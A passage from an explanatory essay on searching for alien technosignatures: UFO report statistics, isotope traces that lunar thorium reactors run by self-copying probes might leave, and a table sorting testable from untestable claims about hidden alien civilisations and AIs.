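Some people believe that we have already seen alien machines in our skies. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible evidence for alien technology, estimates that investigators can explain 90–95% of UFO reports. Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's UFO study, left 6% of 12,000 reports unexplained. A report may remain unexplained only because the data are poor. The review concludes that present data don't strongly support an alien origin, and argues for better instruments, such as cameras, radar and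 microphones that record the same object at once.

### The traces that working machines would leave

A probe that copied itself here would have needed mines, factories and power, so it should have left more traces than a dormant probe. Ellery asks what those traces would be.

He expects very few traces on asteroids. A machine that has to make all its own parts has good reason to waste nothing, so it would recycle its chemicals and build its old equipment into new probes. Many of the minerals it produced, such as clays, also form naturally, though a piece of porcelain would be obviously artificial. Its diggings would be hard to recognise on asteroids that are already piles of rubble.

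He considers the Moon more promising because its gravity makes it a better place for factories. In his example, a ten-tonne factory makes two copies of itself every six months, and so do all the copies. After six and a half years there are about 1.5 million factories, which together use about as much electricity as humanity does. Because lunar nights last two weeks, he suggests that the power would come from nuclear reactors fuelled by thorium from lunar rock. Thorium absorbs a neutron and turns into a form of uranium, which splits. Some of the fragments end up as neodymium-144 and barium-137, which last practically forever. Spent fuel would therefore contain unusually little thorium compared with these two, and sensitive instruments on the Moon could look for that imbalance.

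Ellery expects the imbalance to be widespread, but by his figures it could be easy to miss. The factories would burn about 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, and the Moon's crust holds some ten trillion tonnes. A million years at that rate would use up only 0.04% of it. The evidence would have to come from places where the waste had stayed concentrated.

A strange mixture of isotopes wouldn't be proof either. In 1972, scientists found that uranium from a mine at Oklo, in Gabon, contained unusually little of the isotope that reactors burn. A natural reactor had used some of it up nearly two billion years ago, after groundwater concentrated the uranium. That is less likely to have happened on the Moon, which is dry. *The Search for Technosignatures* also reports the physicist Paul Davies's suggestion that a reactor's age can help show whether it was artificial, because a much younger one could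 not have been natural.

On Earth, the remains of a whole industrial age like ours might fill only a centimetre of sediment. The same review suggests searching such layers for plastics and for plutonium-244 and curium-247, which take millions of years to decay. It suggests starting with layers from times when another star passed within a light year of the Sun. This happens about once every 100,000 years, and a probe at 1% of the speed of light could cross that distance in a century.

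Other traces would be practically impossible to detect. Ellery calculates that a starship might take 760,000 tonnes of helium-3 from Jupiter as fuel, but we would have to measure the planet's helium-3 to about one part in a trillion to notice the loss.

He also considers probes that are still working. They would need repairs every few centuries, and he expects the parts to come from the Moon, where we see no sign of industry. This is some evidence against working probes, but he admits they might rebuild their factories only when they needed them.

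Ellery's most speculative idea is that a visiting probe buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the materials it took. The gift might be a machine that can build anything, hidden in metal-rich ground where only a species with lunar mines would find it. He supports this partly with studies of fairness in chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, which are very weak evidence about alien machines.

### What could prove these ideas wrong

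Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu divide the idea that aliens are nearby but unnoticed into a testable version and an untestable one. In the testable version, the aliens aren't trying to hide, and we have missed their probes because space is large. In the untestable version, a superior civilisation conceals itself, and we can always credit it with whatever powers it needs to escape any search. They say that no observation is evidence for or against the untestable version, but they don't claim it is false.

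The same test separates the claims in this debate:

| Claim | What would count against it | Can we test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations soon stop sending radio signals of the kind we look for | Finding several that have sent them for thousands of years | Yes, but only by finding civilisations |
| The galaxy has 100 million hidden civilisations, and most have enclosed a star | Too few stars with unexplained heat | Yes; surveys already make it unlikely, except for cold spheres |
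| Machines once ran large thorium reactors on the Moon | Normal isotope ratios at all the likely sites | Yes, with sensitive instruments on the Moon |
| A metre-sized probe lies on the Moon's surface | A thorough search of sharp images, with a closer look at anything odd | Yes, and partly with existing images |
| A ten-kilogram probe sleeps in the asteroid belt | A search of the whole belt for objects that small | In principle, but not soon |
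| Advanced AI uses unknown physics and leaves no other trace | Nothing | No |
| AI hides every trace from us on purpose | Nothing | No |

Ivliev claims that no old civilisation has reached us and that expansion is quiet, and we can test these claims separately. Finding an ancient probe would refute the first but support the second, while finding a galaxy that machines had visibly rebuilt would count against the second. He rightly says that the case for such civilisations being rare will grow stronger if careful searches keep finding nothing. For now, that case rests mostly on its simplicity, because the searches have hardly begun.

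Quiet probes could explain the silence if nearly every expanding AI used them. In the earlier example, 100 AIs spread or build on a large scale, and at least 97 of them have to go undetected. That would be easy for those that sent only small probes, but not for any that enclosed large numbers of stars. Ivliev argues against Popov that civilisations differ too much for all of them to stay at home. For the same reason, they are unlikely to all expand quietly. We could have evolved only where no AI had already used up the planets, but this selection effect wouldn't hide what more visible AIs had done to other stars.
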